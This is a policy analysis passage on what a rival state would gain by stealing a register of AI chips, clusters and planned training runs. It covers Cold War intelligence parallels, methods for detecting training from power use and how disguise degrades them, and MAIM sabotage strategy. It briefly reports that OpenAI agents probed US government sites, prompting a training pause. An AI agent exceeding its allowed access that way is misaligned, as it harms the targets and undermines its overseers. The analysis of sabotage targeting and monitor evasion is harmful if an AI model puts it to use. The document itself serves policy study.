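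This example makes the theft look more valuable than it usually would be, partly because it covers only six months. Over two years the same site would grow almost elevenfold, while the error factor would still be 1.609, so the analysts would put the doubling time between about 6 and 9 months. Stolen filings would help most in measuring a recent change in a company's growth rate, such as an acceleration last spring.

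The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An analyst who overestimates a building's cooling by 30 percent in January will probably make the same error in July, because the fans are the same. If so, both capacity figures are 30 percent too high, but the ratio between them is correct.

Averaging over a whole country's sites shrinks the errors further. With 25 sites of equal size and independent errors, the error factor for six-month growth falls from 1.609 to 1.10, which puts the doubling time between about 6 and just over 8 months. A real country's sites differ in size, and the largest dominate the total, but 99 sites are still plenty to average over. Chip sales provide a separate check that does not depend on finding any buildings.

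Averaging does not remove two kinds of error. First, analysts will underestimate growth everywhere if they don't notice that companies have switched to faster chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the computing capacity of those shipments doubled. Second, analysts can mistake the discovery of old sites for growth. Epoch AI's coverage of the world's capacity roughly tripled in a year, so the total in its database would have roughly tripled even if nobody had built anything. An analyst has to reconstruct each newly found site's history before including it in a growth rate.

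### What successive filings would add

One stolen copy of a register that followed the 2024 model would show an adversary the current clusters and the plans for the next six months. Forecasts from open sources are rather weak over that period, even for famous sites. In June, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents by October, but its newest estimate is 770,000. Its projection of 1.0 million for Abilene by November was almost exactly right. It also expected the record for a single site to stay at about 1.1 million until the second half of 2027, but Colossus 2 is already a third above that. Some of these differences may come from corrections to the size estimates rather than unexpected changes in construction. A rival with the companies' own plans would probably have forecast more accurately.

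Companies also fall behind their plans, and an adversary that stole several filings could measure by how much. If a company said in both April and July that it planned to have 300,000 chips in October, then reported 180,000, the adversary would learn of the delay and could discount the company's next plan accordingly. Satellite images would show that a building was late, but not that chips were late arriving at a finished one.

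A chip-by-chip register would record deliveries but not whether the chips were running. Epoch AI's sales figures have the same gap, so it assumes a three-month lag before chips are in operation. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by about a quarter in three months, so an analyst whose estimate of the lag is off by three months will misjudge operating capacity by about a quarter. The estimated growth rate will still be right as long as the lag stays the same. If a power shortage left chips in warehouses, sales would keep rising while operating capacity stalled, and a rival with registers of both chips and clusters could see the backlog.

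Chip retirements matter less for now. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because most chips last several years and the stock is so new that subtracting them would make little difference. A chip-by-chip register could record retirements if owners had to report scrapping chips.

Companies' shares of the world's AI computing capacity are partly public. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The published estimates for the leading developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Stolen records would give an adversary more exact estimates and show sooner when one developer was pulling ahead of the others.

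### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Better knowledge of a competitor's growth may ease a race rather than worsen it. A government that cannot tell how fast its competitor is building may plan for the worst case, and accurate figures might persuade it to spend less. The United States had this problem twice in the early Cold War, when it overestimated first the number of Soviet heavy bombers and then the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

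A 1955 Soviet air show contributed heavily to the first scare. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a total force of up to 40 by the usual rules of thumb, and estimates of Soviet production rose rapidly.

| Forecast | Forecast number | Later evidence |
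|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, mid-1957 (made in 1956) | about 220 | 65 to 85 in May 1957 |
| Heavy bombers, 1960 (made in 1957) | 400 to 600 | 100 to 200, in the 1958 forecast |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1961 (made in February 1960) | 140 to 200 | 10 to 25 in September 1961 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1963 (made in September 1961) | 75 to 125 | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |

In June and July 1956, the U-2 spy plane flew over nine Soviet bomber bases and photographed no Bison bombers, according to the Cold War Museum. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The photographs gave President Eisenhower's administration grounds to cut back requests for more B-52 bombers.

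The forecasts took longer to come down than the counts. Ten months after the flights, CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the force at less than half of the previous year's forecast. But the standing estimate for mid-1960 was still about 800 heavy bombers, and the memo advised waiting for more evidence before revising it. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared the next two annual estimates. The 1957 version still forecast 400 to 600 bombers and tankers for 1960, and only the 1958 version cut this to between 100 and 200. Analysts can correct a count when they see that an airfield is empty, but a growth forecast also depends on what they think the other side intends to build.

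The missile estimates went wrong in a similar way. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts thought it could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that the analysts knew the missile well from monitoring test flights, but had only fragmentary evidence about production and deployment. They did not take the lack of confirmed launch sites as a sign that there were none, and they assumed a large, steady buildup. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed some.

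Corona, the first American photo-reconnaissance satellite program, began returning pictures in August 1960. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, examined some of them himself in January 1961 and found no Soviet missile launchers. That September, a national estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the estimated number of launchers to between 10 and 25. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He believed there had been about 50 in mid-1961 and would be about 250 by mid-1963.

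The same estimate also gave a new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The analysts based it on the number of launch complexes probably under construction and the time needed to finish one. A later estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, counted 105 to 120 in October 1963. Although the analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half of the likely deployment areas, this forecast was far more accurate than their earlier ones, which relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions. Epoch AI projects data-center capacity in much the same way, from buildings already under construction.

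The effects on policy were mixed. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), Eisenhower already thought the Soviet threat was inflated and wanted to hold down the budget deficit. The U-2 pictures therefore supported a decision he was inclined to make anyway. President Kennedy asked Congress in March 1961 to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs, although McNamara had already seen the satellite pictures. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. American officials may also have alarmed Moscow when they publicly described their country's superiority in October 1961. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba the following year. Accurate figures seem to restrain spending when they are less frightening than the guesses they replace and reach a leader who wants to spend less.

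### Whether the parallel holds for AI chips

The Soviet missile force grew about as fast as AI computing capacity is growing today, so rapid growth does not rule out the comparison. The Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961 and between 105 and 120 in October 1963, which means the force doubled every seven to twelve months. American analysts could keep up because they could see the launch complexes being built long before the missiles were ready.

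The parallel is also weaker because analysts can count missile launchers directly in a photograph, but have to infer which chips a data center holds and how many. A company can also increase a building's capacity by replacing its chips, with little change outside. Reassuring evidence about an AI competitor would therefore need updating more often, and might never be as convincing as a photograph of an empty missile site.

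The truth might not reassure Beijing anyway. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Even if China's capacity doubled every nine months and America's did not grow, China would need more than two years to catch up. A stolen American register would confirm a large and growing lead that Beijing can already see, and its list of plans could well strengthen the case for China to spend more.

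The US government knows much less about the growth of China's computing capacity than the Chinese government knows about America's. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters through 2030, it left China out for lack of information. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output of AI chips in 2025 at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Estimates of smuggled capacity range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates vary so much that an American official could argue for almost any rate of Chinese growth, much as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles. A Chinese register could settle part of the dispute, although smugglers' customers would have little reason to report their chips honestly.

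### Confusing announced, built and operating capacity

Assessors most often misjudge growth by mixing announced capacity, capacity in finished buildings, and operating capacity. For example, a file on Huawei's Horinger site could list all of these as "capacity": the 170 megawatts operating, the 351 megawatts Epoch AI projects for early 2028, and an unconfirmed second phase, mentioned in one report, that could bring the campus to 50 buildings.

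Confusing planned capacity with operating capacity can make a site appear to grow when it has not. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Amazon's New Carlisle site 1,037 megawatts of operating IT power and 1,925 when it is complete in 2028. An assessor who takes the first figure from one filing and the second from another filing six months later will calculate a doubling time of just under seven months, even if Amazon added no chips in between. Under the 2024 proposal, the same expansion could also appear in two successive notices, and an assessor who added them up would count it twice.

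The mix-up can also lead an assessor to overestimate what a thief has learned. Suppose the stolen register gives New Carlisle's operating capacity as 1,037 megawatts and a news story says 1,925. Both figures are right, and the operating one was already in a public database. But an assessor who compares them could conclude that the public figure was wrong by almost a factor of two and that the theft corrected it.

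## Learning when frontier training runs start

The size and growth of a country's clusters limit what its companies can train, but a rival can't tell from them when a new model is coming. A cluster that opens in March might be used for a frontier training run that same week, or it might be used all year for inference (running finished models for customers).

A register that lists only chips would show when a cluster was ready, which is the earliest a training run could start there. A rival can often estimate that date to within a few months from satellite images. A register that also covered training runs would show that a company intended to start one, how large it would be and roughly when it would start. Among the designs discussed earlier, only the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered runs, through notices of those planned for the next six months. An assessor would still have to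 check whether the forms ask for a start date, because a notice that a run will start "within six months" is worth much less to a rival than one with a date.

### What a rival could do with a date

Knowing when a training run will start would warn a rival of a new capability. If a rival knows that a run ten times larger than any before it will start in March and take a month, it can expect a stronger model to exist in April, perhaps well before the company announces one. It could tell its own developers to release a model sooner, or strengthen its government networks in case the new model is better at hacking. Strengthening networks is probably the more valuable response, because a few months is long enough to make progress. The rival could not build a matching cluster in that time, since a major American data center takes about two years to build.

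A start date would also help an adversary time its espionage. A model's weights change throughout training and are usually most valuable at the end. An intelligence service that expected to lose its source inside a company after one theft would therefore rather wait for the finished weights. But a source with access to the weights would often know the training schedule too, so the register might add little.

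Timing also matters to a state that hopes to deter or delay a competitor by interfering with a training run, because the state can interrupt the run only while it is under way. A stolen date's usefulness for this purpose depends partly on how long the run lasts.

### How long a run takes

The duration of a run follows from its size and the speed of the cluster:

duration = operations needed / (peak operations per second × utilisation)

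Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly to waiting for data or for each other. With a run and a cluster exactly at the 2024 proposal's thresholds, and 40 percent utilisation, the formula gives

10^26 / (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The largest clusters are now much faster. Take a run ten times as large on 1.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's newest estimate for Colossus 2. At the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI uses, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster's peak is 2.8 × 10^21:

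10^27 / (2.8 × 10^21 × 0.4) = 893,000 seconds, or about 10 days

The run would take about 21 days either at 16-bit precision or with half the cluster busy with other work. Utilisation makes less difference, as the run would take 14 days at 30 percent and 8 days at 50 percent.

Suppose a register contains only past activity, and companies report each quarter's runs 15 days after the quarter ends. The 10-day run would always be over by then, even if it had started on the last day of the quarter. The 29-day run would still be going only if it had started in the last two weeks of the quarter, so a thief who read the report on the day it arrived would have about a 15 percent chance of catching the run in progress. For runs of this length, quarterly reports of past activity would usually arrive too late to act on. They would be more useful for a very long run. A run of 10^28 operations would take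 the larger cluster more than three months and would almost certainly still be under way when the first report came in.

A rival could steal a notice of a planned run several weeks after it was filed and still have time to prepare. Under the 2024 proposal's schedule, the first notice to include a run would normally arrive three to six months before the run starts.

### Detecting a run from its power use

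A rival without the register might try to detect training from its power use. In a large run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls together, about once a second. Chips running inference answer many unrelated requests, so their power use has no common rhythm.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could pick out this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power use. For training, they adapted a published model in which the chips go through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second and draw about 30 percent less power while they exchange results. They wrote the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measurements. Each simulated data center also ran eight smaller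 training jobs in the background, and the detector had to classify the main job as training or inference.

The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. The rhythm drifts because every chip waits for the slowest, so a single overheated chip can slow down the whole run. To follow the drift, the detector looks for the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies with few jumps. Its score is the average strength along the best path, minus a penalty for each jump. If the score is higher than in 99 percent of the simulations without a main training run, the detector reports training.

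The detection method caught every run when the rhythm was fairly steady and 96 percent when it drifted the most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 59 percent after a small drift. The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute period, so an observer watching a site all day would get about three false alarms, but a run that lasts for days gives the observer many more chances to confirm it.

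These figures are predictions about real data centers. The study's only hardware measurements came from a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and mainly concerned the overhead of disguising a run. The rhythm was faint because the chip had no others to wait for. The meter also detects only a regular rhythm, which some large batches of inference work share with training. The meter would not reveal how many operations the company planned to use.

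Evidence from real hardware is stronger, but it comes from measurements taken much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the moment at the end of each step when the chip updates the model's weights, which never happens in inference.

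A follow-up in November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. Its software learned only what the operator's declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

Chips also have built-in sensors for power, temperature and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with about 98 percent accuracy. They also cite earlier work that found systematic power differences between training and inference across a fleet of Microsoft cloud servers, so the effect also appears outside laboratory tests on one chip. A rival that hacked the operator's computers might be able to read the sensors from abroad, but it would probably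 find the training schedule on those computers too.

An operator could lower the accuracy in all of these studies by disguising its work, except in Kimpson's November follow-up, whose method still flagged at least 99.9 percent of the disguised training. Disguise is a serious problem for an arms-control inspector but less of one for a spy, because a company training a model in the ordinary way has no reason to disguise it. The spy's difficulty is getting the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that their probe needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

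### What an outsider can see from a distance

Network traffic could reveal a good deal about a cluster's work, but two proposals for using it also require the operator to let someone install equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes devices that would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving the data center, so that an inspector could check the operator's account later.

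In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed ways to find hidden data centers and asked how small a site each could detect. They judged satellites the only physical method usable without anyone's cooperation. Satellites can detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, because a site of that size needs cooling machinery that looks out of place on a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single image classifier, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A national intelligence agency may be able to detect smaller sites.

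Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the airspace. Power records need the utility's cooperation, and they show only that a site uses a lot of electricity day and night, as smelters and cryptocurrency mines do. They are also much too coarse to show the rhythm of training, because utilities usually bill from averages over 15 minutes or more. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, meter readings averaged over half a second were enough to detect 94 percent of runs, but averaging over a full second cut that to 32 percent.

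| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data center and its cooling | None | Real images |
| Aerial photographs | The same, in more detail | Airspace | Inferred from satellite results |
| Utility records | A large, steady load | The utility | Counts of similar sites |
| Fast meter on the facility's supply | A rhythm typical of training | The site | Simulation |
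| Probe on a chip's power cable | Training or inference on that chip | The hardware | Measurements on one H200 |
| Chips' built-in sensors | Training or inference on those chips | The operator's software | Measurements on several kinds of chip |
| Network gateway | Whether traffic matches declared work | The site | Design only |

The first three methods can locate facilities but don't detect training runs. Heat doesn't reveal a training run either, because inference also produces it. Turning fans, as at Huawei's Horinger site, are a sign only that a building is operating. The dates of planned runs would therefore add more to what a rival knows than most locations or capacities would.

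This comparison leaves out spies and hackers, who may learn a training schedule without going near the power supply. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence work among their six main ways to verify an agreement because a state may be able to do it alone, but they call its effectiveness unclear. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements.

### What companies disclose themselves

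Companies rarely announce the start of an ordinary run, but they disclosed several interruptions in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI also wrote that its largest planned frontier run of this kind remained on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and tests.

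A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of it on September 25. The next day, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The end of the pause became public about three weeks after it happened, on October 23, when OpenAI said that it had resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

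Beijing could follow these events through public news reports. On September 29, while the pause was still in force, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 covered it in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"), drawing partly on a report by the state broadcaster. The article dated the incident behind the pause to September 20 and said OpenAI would begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one. Two months later Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay at OpenAI's main competitor.

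The disclosures also show that planned dates can change quickly, so a stolen schedule is most useful to a rival that also follows the news. If the 2024 proposal had been in force, and OpenAI had filed on July 15 a planned date for the large run it later put on hold, the filing would have been wrong by late August. A rival that trusted it would have been worse informed than one that read OpenAI's website.

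Companies disclosed these pauses for particular reasons, including safety incidents and pressure from lawmakers, so a rival could not count on similar announcements about other runs. OpenAI also gave no start date for the run on hold, though the next quarterly notice might well have included one.

### New official records of planned runs

Several recent proposals would give governments information about training runs even if they never registered chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. To use that power, an agency would need an assessment before the run began. These assessments would form an official record of planned runs, possibly held by a different department from the one that tracks chips.

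Amodei also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If the start of the wait were public, a rival could work out the earliest end date. The proposal would place evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. These evaluators would presumably know about upcoming runs, so their employers' files could be worth stealing too.

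In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI calls for a record tied even more closely to individual runs. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past incidents. If a government collected these documents, a thief would get evidence of an approaching run and a description of the measures protecting it, much as with the answers to the 2024 proposal's questionnaire.

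The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would create a less sensitive file. Developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks and publish the findings, so a thief would gain mainly what they had not published. The framework identifies the models it covers by their capabilities and the largest developers by revenue and spending, so it would not need a list of clusters.

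International proposals often go further, and four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require an authority to approve certain runs before training. Two of the four would require a license for runs of 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the 2024 proposal's threshold for runs. A cluster at the 2024 proposal's cluster threshold could finish such a run in about three days, so the authority's file would contain many more runs, most of them of little interest to a rival. If the authority were international, foreign officials might also see the file directly.

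### What a start date does not reveal

A rival that knew the date and size of a run would still not know how the company planned to train the model or what data it would use. The rival could match the size of the run if it had enough chips, but two companies can each use 10^27 operations and get models of very different quality, depending on their methods and data.

Much of a company's progress may come from runs other than its largest. The 2024 proposal applied its threshold to each run separately, so twenty experiments of 5 × 10^25 operations would use as much computing as one run of 10^27 without requiring any notice. OpenAI's summer disclosure showed that the company was still training models at a smaller scale and learning from them while its largest run was on hold. A rival that saw no large runs scheduled and concluded that American progress had halted would have been mistaken.

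Reinforcement learning also makes dates harder to interpret, because a developer can apply it repeatedly to an existing model. The start of the original training run may therefore be a poor guide to when the model will become dangerous or commercially important. A register might list the later rounds as separate runs, as part of the first run, or not at all if they fall below the threshold. The assessor needs to know which rule the companies followed to tell what a listed start date refers to.

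Companies can also spread one run over several sites. A register organized by cluster might then list three medium-sized clusters without showing that they were training the same model, while an entry for the run itself could show its full size. Neither kind of entry would show whether the training had worked. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have reported the results of safety tests, but in a later filing, perhaps after the model had been released and the rival had tried it.

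## Choosing sites for sabotage or attack under mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that knew where a competitor's clusters were, and when a frontier training run would start, could try to stop the run. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that great powers would do this. It called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

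"Superintelligence Strategy", which introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), also urges governments to keep reliable track of advanced AI chips, so that they can keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. A government that did this would probably need some kind of register. A rival that stole the register would have a list of the hardware it might threaten under MAIM.

### The proposal and its conditions for stability

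The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. A rival has reason to fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and his coauthors expect it to disable the project before either happens. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next.

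The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. MAIM differs in that the sabotage comes before the dangerous system exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

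*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no state could build an AI monopoly undisturbed, because large AI projects are already so easy to spy on and sabotage. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and recommends that states preserve it. The paper favors understandings that nobody will fortify data centers, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses so that both would remain vulnerable.

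The paper arranges a state's options as a ladder. The lowest step is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which the victim may not recognize as an attack. The next steps are overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers or their power plants. The highest step is broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, physical strikes are probably unnecessary because the lower steps should be enough.

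It also sets conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Each side should tell the other what it would do at each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centers far from cities. States should be able to use inspections as well as espionage to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers. Advanced chips should be kept from groups that deterrence might not restrain.

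### What a state must know at each step

MAIM concerns projects, whereas most registers list hardware. A rival that wanted to carry out the threat would have to connect the two. It would need to know which company was attempting something dangerous, which sites the company used, whether a decisive run was under way, who else depended on those sites, and whether the company could continue elsewhere. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the only register design discussed earlier that covers plans and protective measures, would answer some of these questions:

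| Step | What the rival must know | What a 2024-style register would supply | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Which projects deserve attention | Companies, large runs, plans for six months | Research ideas, smaller runs |
| Covert sabotage | Which run matters, when it is under way, how the project works inside | Planned runs and a description of protective measures | Most of the project's inner workings, and any changes since the filing |
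| Overt cyberattack | Which site the project depends on and who else uses it | Cluster, holder and perhaps the tenant | Other customers, and whether the work could move |
| Physical strike | Place, importance, harm to others, likely retaliation | Capacity and some version of the location | Most of the harm to others, and all of the retaliation |
| Broader hostilities | What the other government values and what it would fight for | Nothing | Everything |

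At the espionage step, the register would save the rival time by showing which companies planned the largest training runs, but the rival already watches most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a competitor's AI development.

Covert sabotage depends much more on details from inside the project, most of which would never enter a government file. The exception is the answers about protective measures, which would be more useful to a thief planning sabotage than any list of sites. That is a good reason to store them separately or not collect them at all.

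A physical strike needs a location, which is the register field that people usually worry about first. For the largest American sites, that field adds less than any other to what an adversary can already learn. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that a rival could easily see a giant government AI project from orbit.

Judging what else an attack would harm is harder than finding the building. A map shows whether a data center is near a city, but neither a map nor a register that names only the holder would show whether the chips inside also run software for hospitals, banks or the armed forces. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. A rival that relied on the register could therefore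 badly underestimate the response.

### Why finding a project is not enough to disable it

Suppose a developer has three sites with 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents, and is using the largest for a run of 10^27 operations. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, the run takes about 29 days. On day 20 the site goes out of service. If the developer has a day-old copy of the model elsewhere, it can finish the run at the second-largest site in another 16 or 17 days, about eight days late. If it has no copy, it must start again there, which takes 48 days, and the run ends about 39 days late.

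Both cases assume the developer can clear the second site of other work. A rival that knew only about the largest site might expect an attack there to stop the project, when it would delay the run by several weeks at most. With a register that linked all three sites to the same developer, the rival would see that hitting one would achieve little. It might then give up the attack or add the other two sites to its targets.

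*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argues that developers would plausibly notice damage from covert interference, because they monitor a model's performance closely during training, and go back to an earlier version. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. Such games reflect their designers' assumptions, but nobody has better evidence about a contest of this kind between great powers.

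Losing a site also reduces what the developer can do later, though rapid growth makes up for much of this. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every nine months, about the rate at which worldwide chip sales have grown, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the country is back at its old level after t months, where

2^(t/9) − 0.9 = 1, so t = 9 × log2(1.9) = 8.3 months

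The attack means the country takes about 14 months to reach twice its old capacity instead of nine, but it reaches four times the old capacity less than three months late. The delay shrinks because most of the chips the country will own in two years haven't been made yet.

The calculation favors the defender because it leaves out the need for powered buildings to house the new chips and investors willing to pay for them. It also assumes that the supply of chips isn't disrupted. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the hardware supply chain for months or years, which would make the delay much longer. But a register of chips and clusters doesn't cover the factories that make the chips, so stealing it would hardly help an attacker block the supply.

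The defender could also move its remaining capacity to the project that matters most. If the leading developer used a fifth of the country's capacity and an attack destroyed half of every company's chips, the government could restore the developer to its old size by giving it two-fifths of what was left. Customers would lose services, and the project might come under military control, leaving the attacker facing a national program instead of a company.

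There is less dispute over whether sabotage can only delay a project than over what the delay is worth. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a state could credibly threaten an attack that might well fail. A nuclear strike almost certainly devastates its target, but a company can rebuild a data center or train its model elsewhere. MIRI considers the threat of delay too weak to deter a state that believes it is close to dominating the world. The threat would have to include wider punishment, which would raise the risk of war.

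Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may avoid the riskiest methods if those are the most likely to provoke an attack. A delay could also help a rival a lot if it is close behind. In the spring of 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If the gap were still that size, six months of disruption could close it, while a rival three years behind would gain much less.

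### Recognizing a dangerous project

A state that threatens sabotage also has to know when to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts that point at when a rival's project threatens to upset the balance of power, and Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. A register would not show whether a rival had reached that point, because the same 100,000 chips could be automating research, training an ordinary model or answering customers' questions.

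In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centers are poor measures of progress on their own, because new algorithms and better use of data can matter as much. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model surprised American officials and developers because it needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. If the United States had stolen a Chinese register the month before, American officials might well have become more complacent.

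The opposite mistake is also possible. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is rushing toward superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Even an accurate register would make this mistake easier if it listed quantities without uses, because an official count looks more authoritative than an estimate from satellite images.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but argue that it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense of their proposal, but it doesn't help an official who has to interpret a stolen file.

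Critics also doubt that there is a clear line to enforce. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. MIRI adds that fully automated research is a very late place to draw the line, because a country might go from permitted work, such as having AI systems write software, to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

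Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. By their account, American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. States can also clarify their limits through talks or through small acts of sabotage that serve as warnings.

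Ambiguity about what would trigger sabotage or attack may well make a competitor more cautious. But the state making the threat needs evidence to decide when to carry it out, and the ambiguity makes that evidence harder to interpret, however good the register is.

The usefulness of a stolen register also depends on how long a recursion takes. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas MIRI considers days or weeks possible. A six-month recursion would overlap with at least one of the 2024 proposal's quarterly filing dates and probably two, though the companies' answers might not identify it. A two-week recursion would usually begin and end between filings. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a stolen register could show at most that a company had enough chips to attempt one.

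MIRI therefore suggests drawing the line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power needed for frontier development. This would make a register far more important. A list of clusters would be direct evidence of whether two states were complying with an agreement not to build any above a certain size, but it is only background information if the line is automated research. An assessor can't judge how much stealing the register would help a rival enforce its threats without knowing what the rival has threatened to act on.

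### The argument that a leak would support deterrence

On one view, the theft of a register could make both countries safer, because it would make one country's projects more visible to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", which weakens any bid for dominance. They expect an opaque, heavily fortified race to produce panic.

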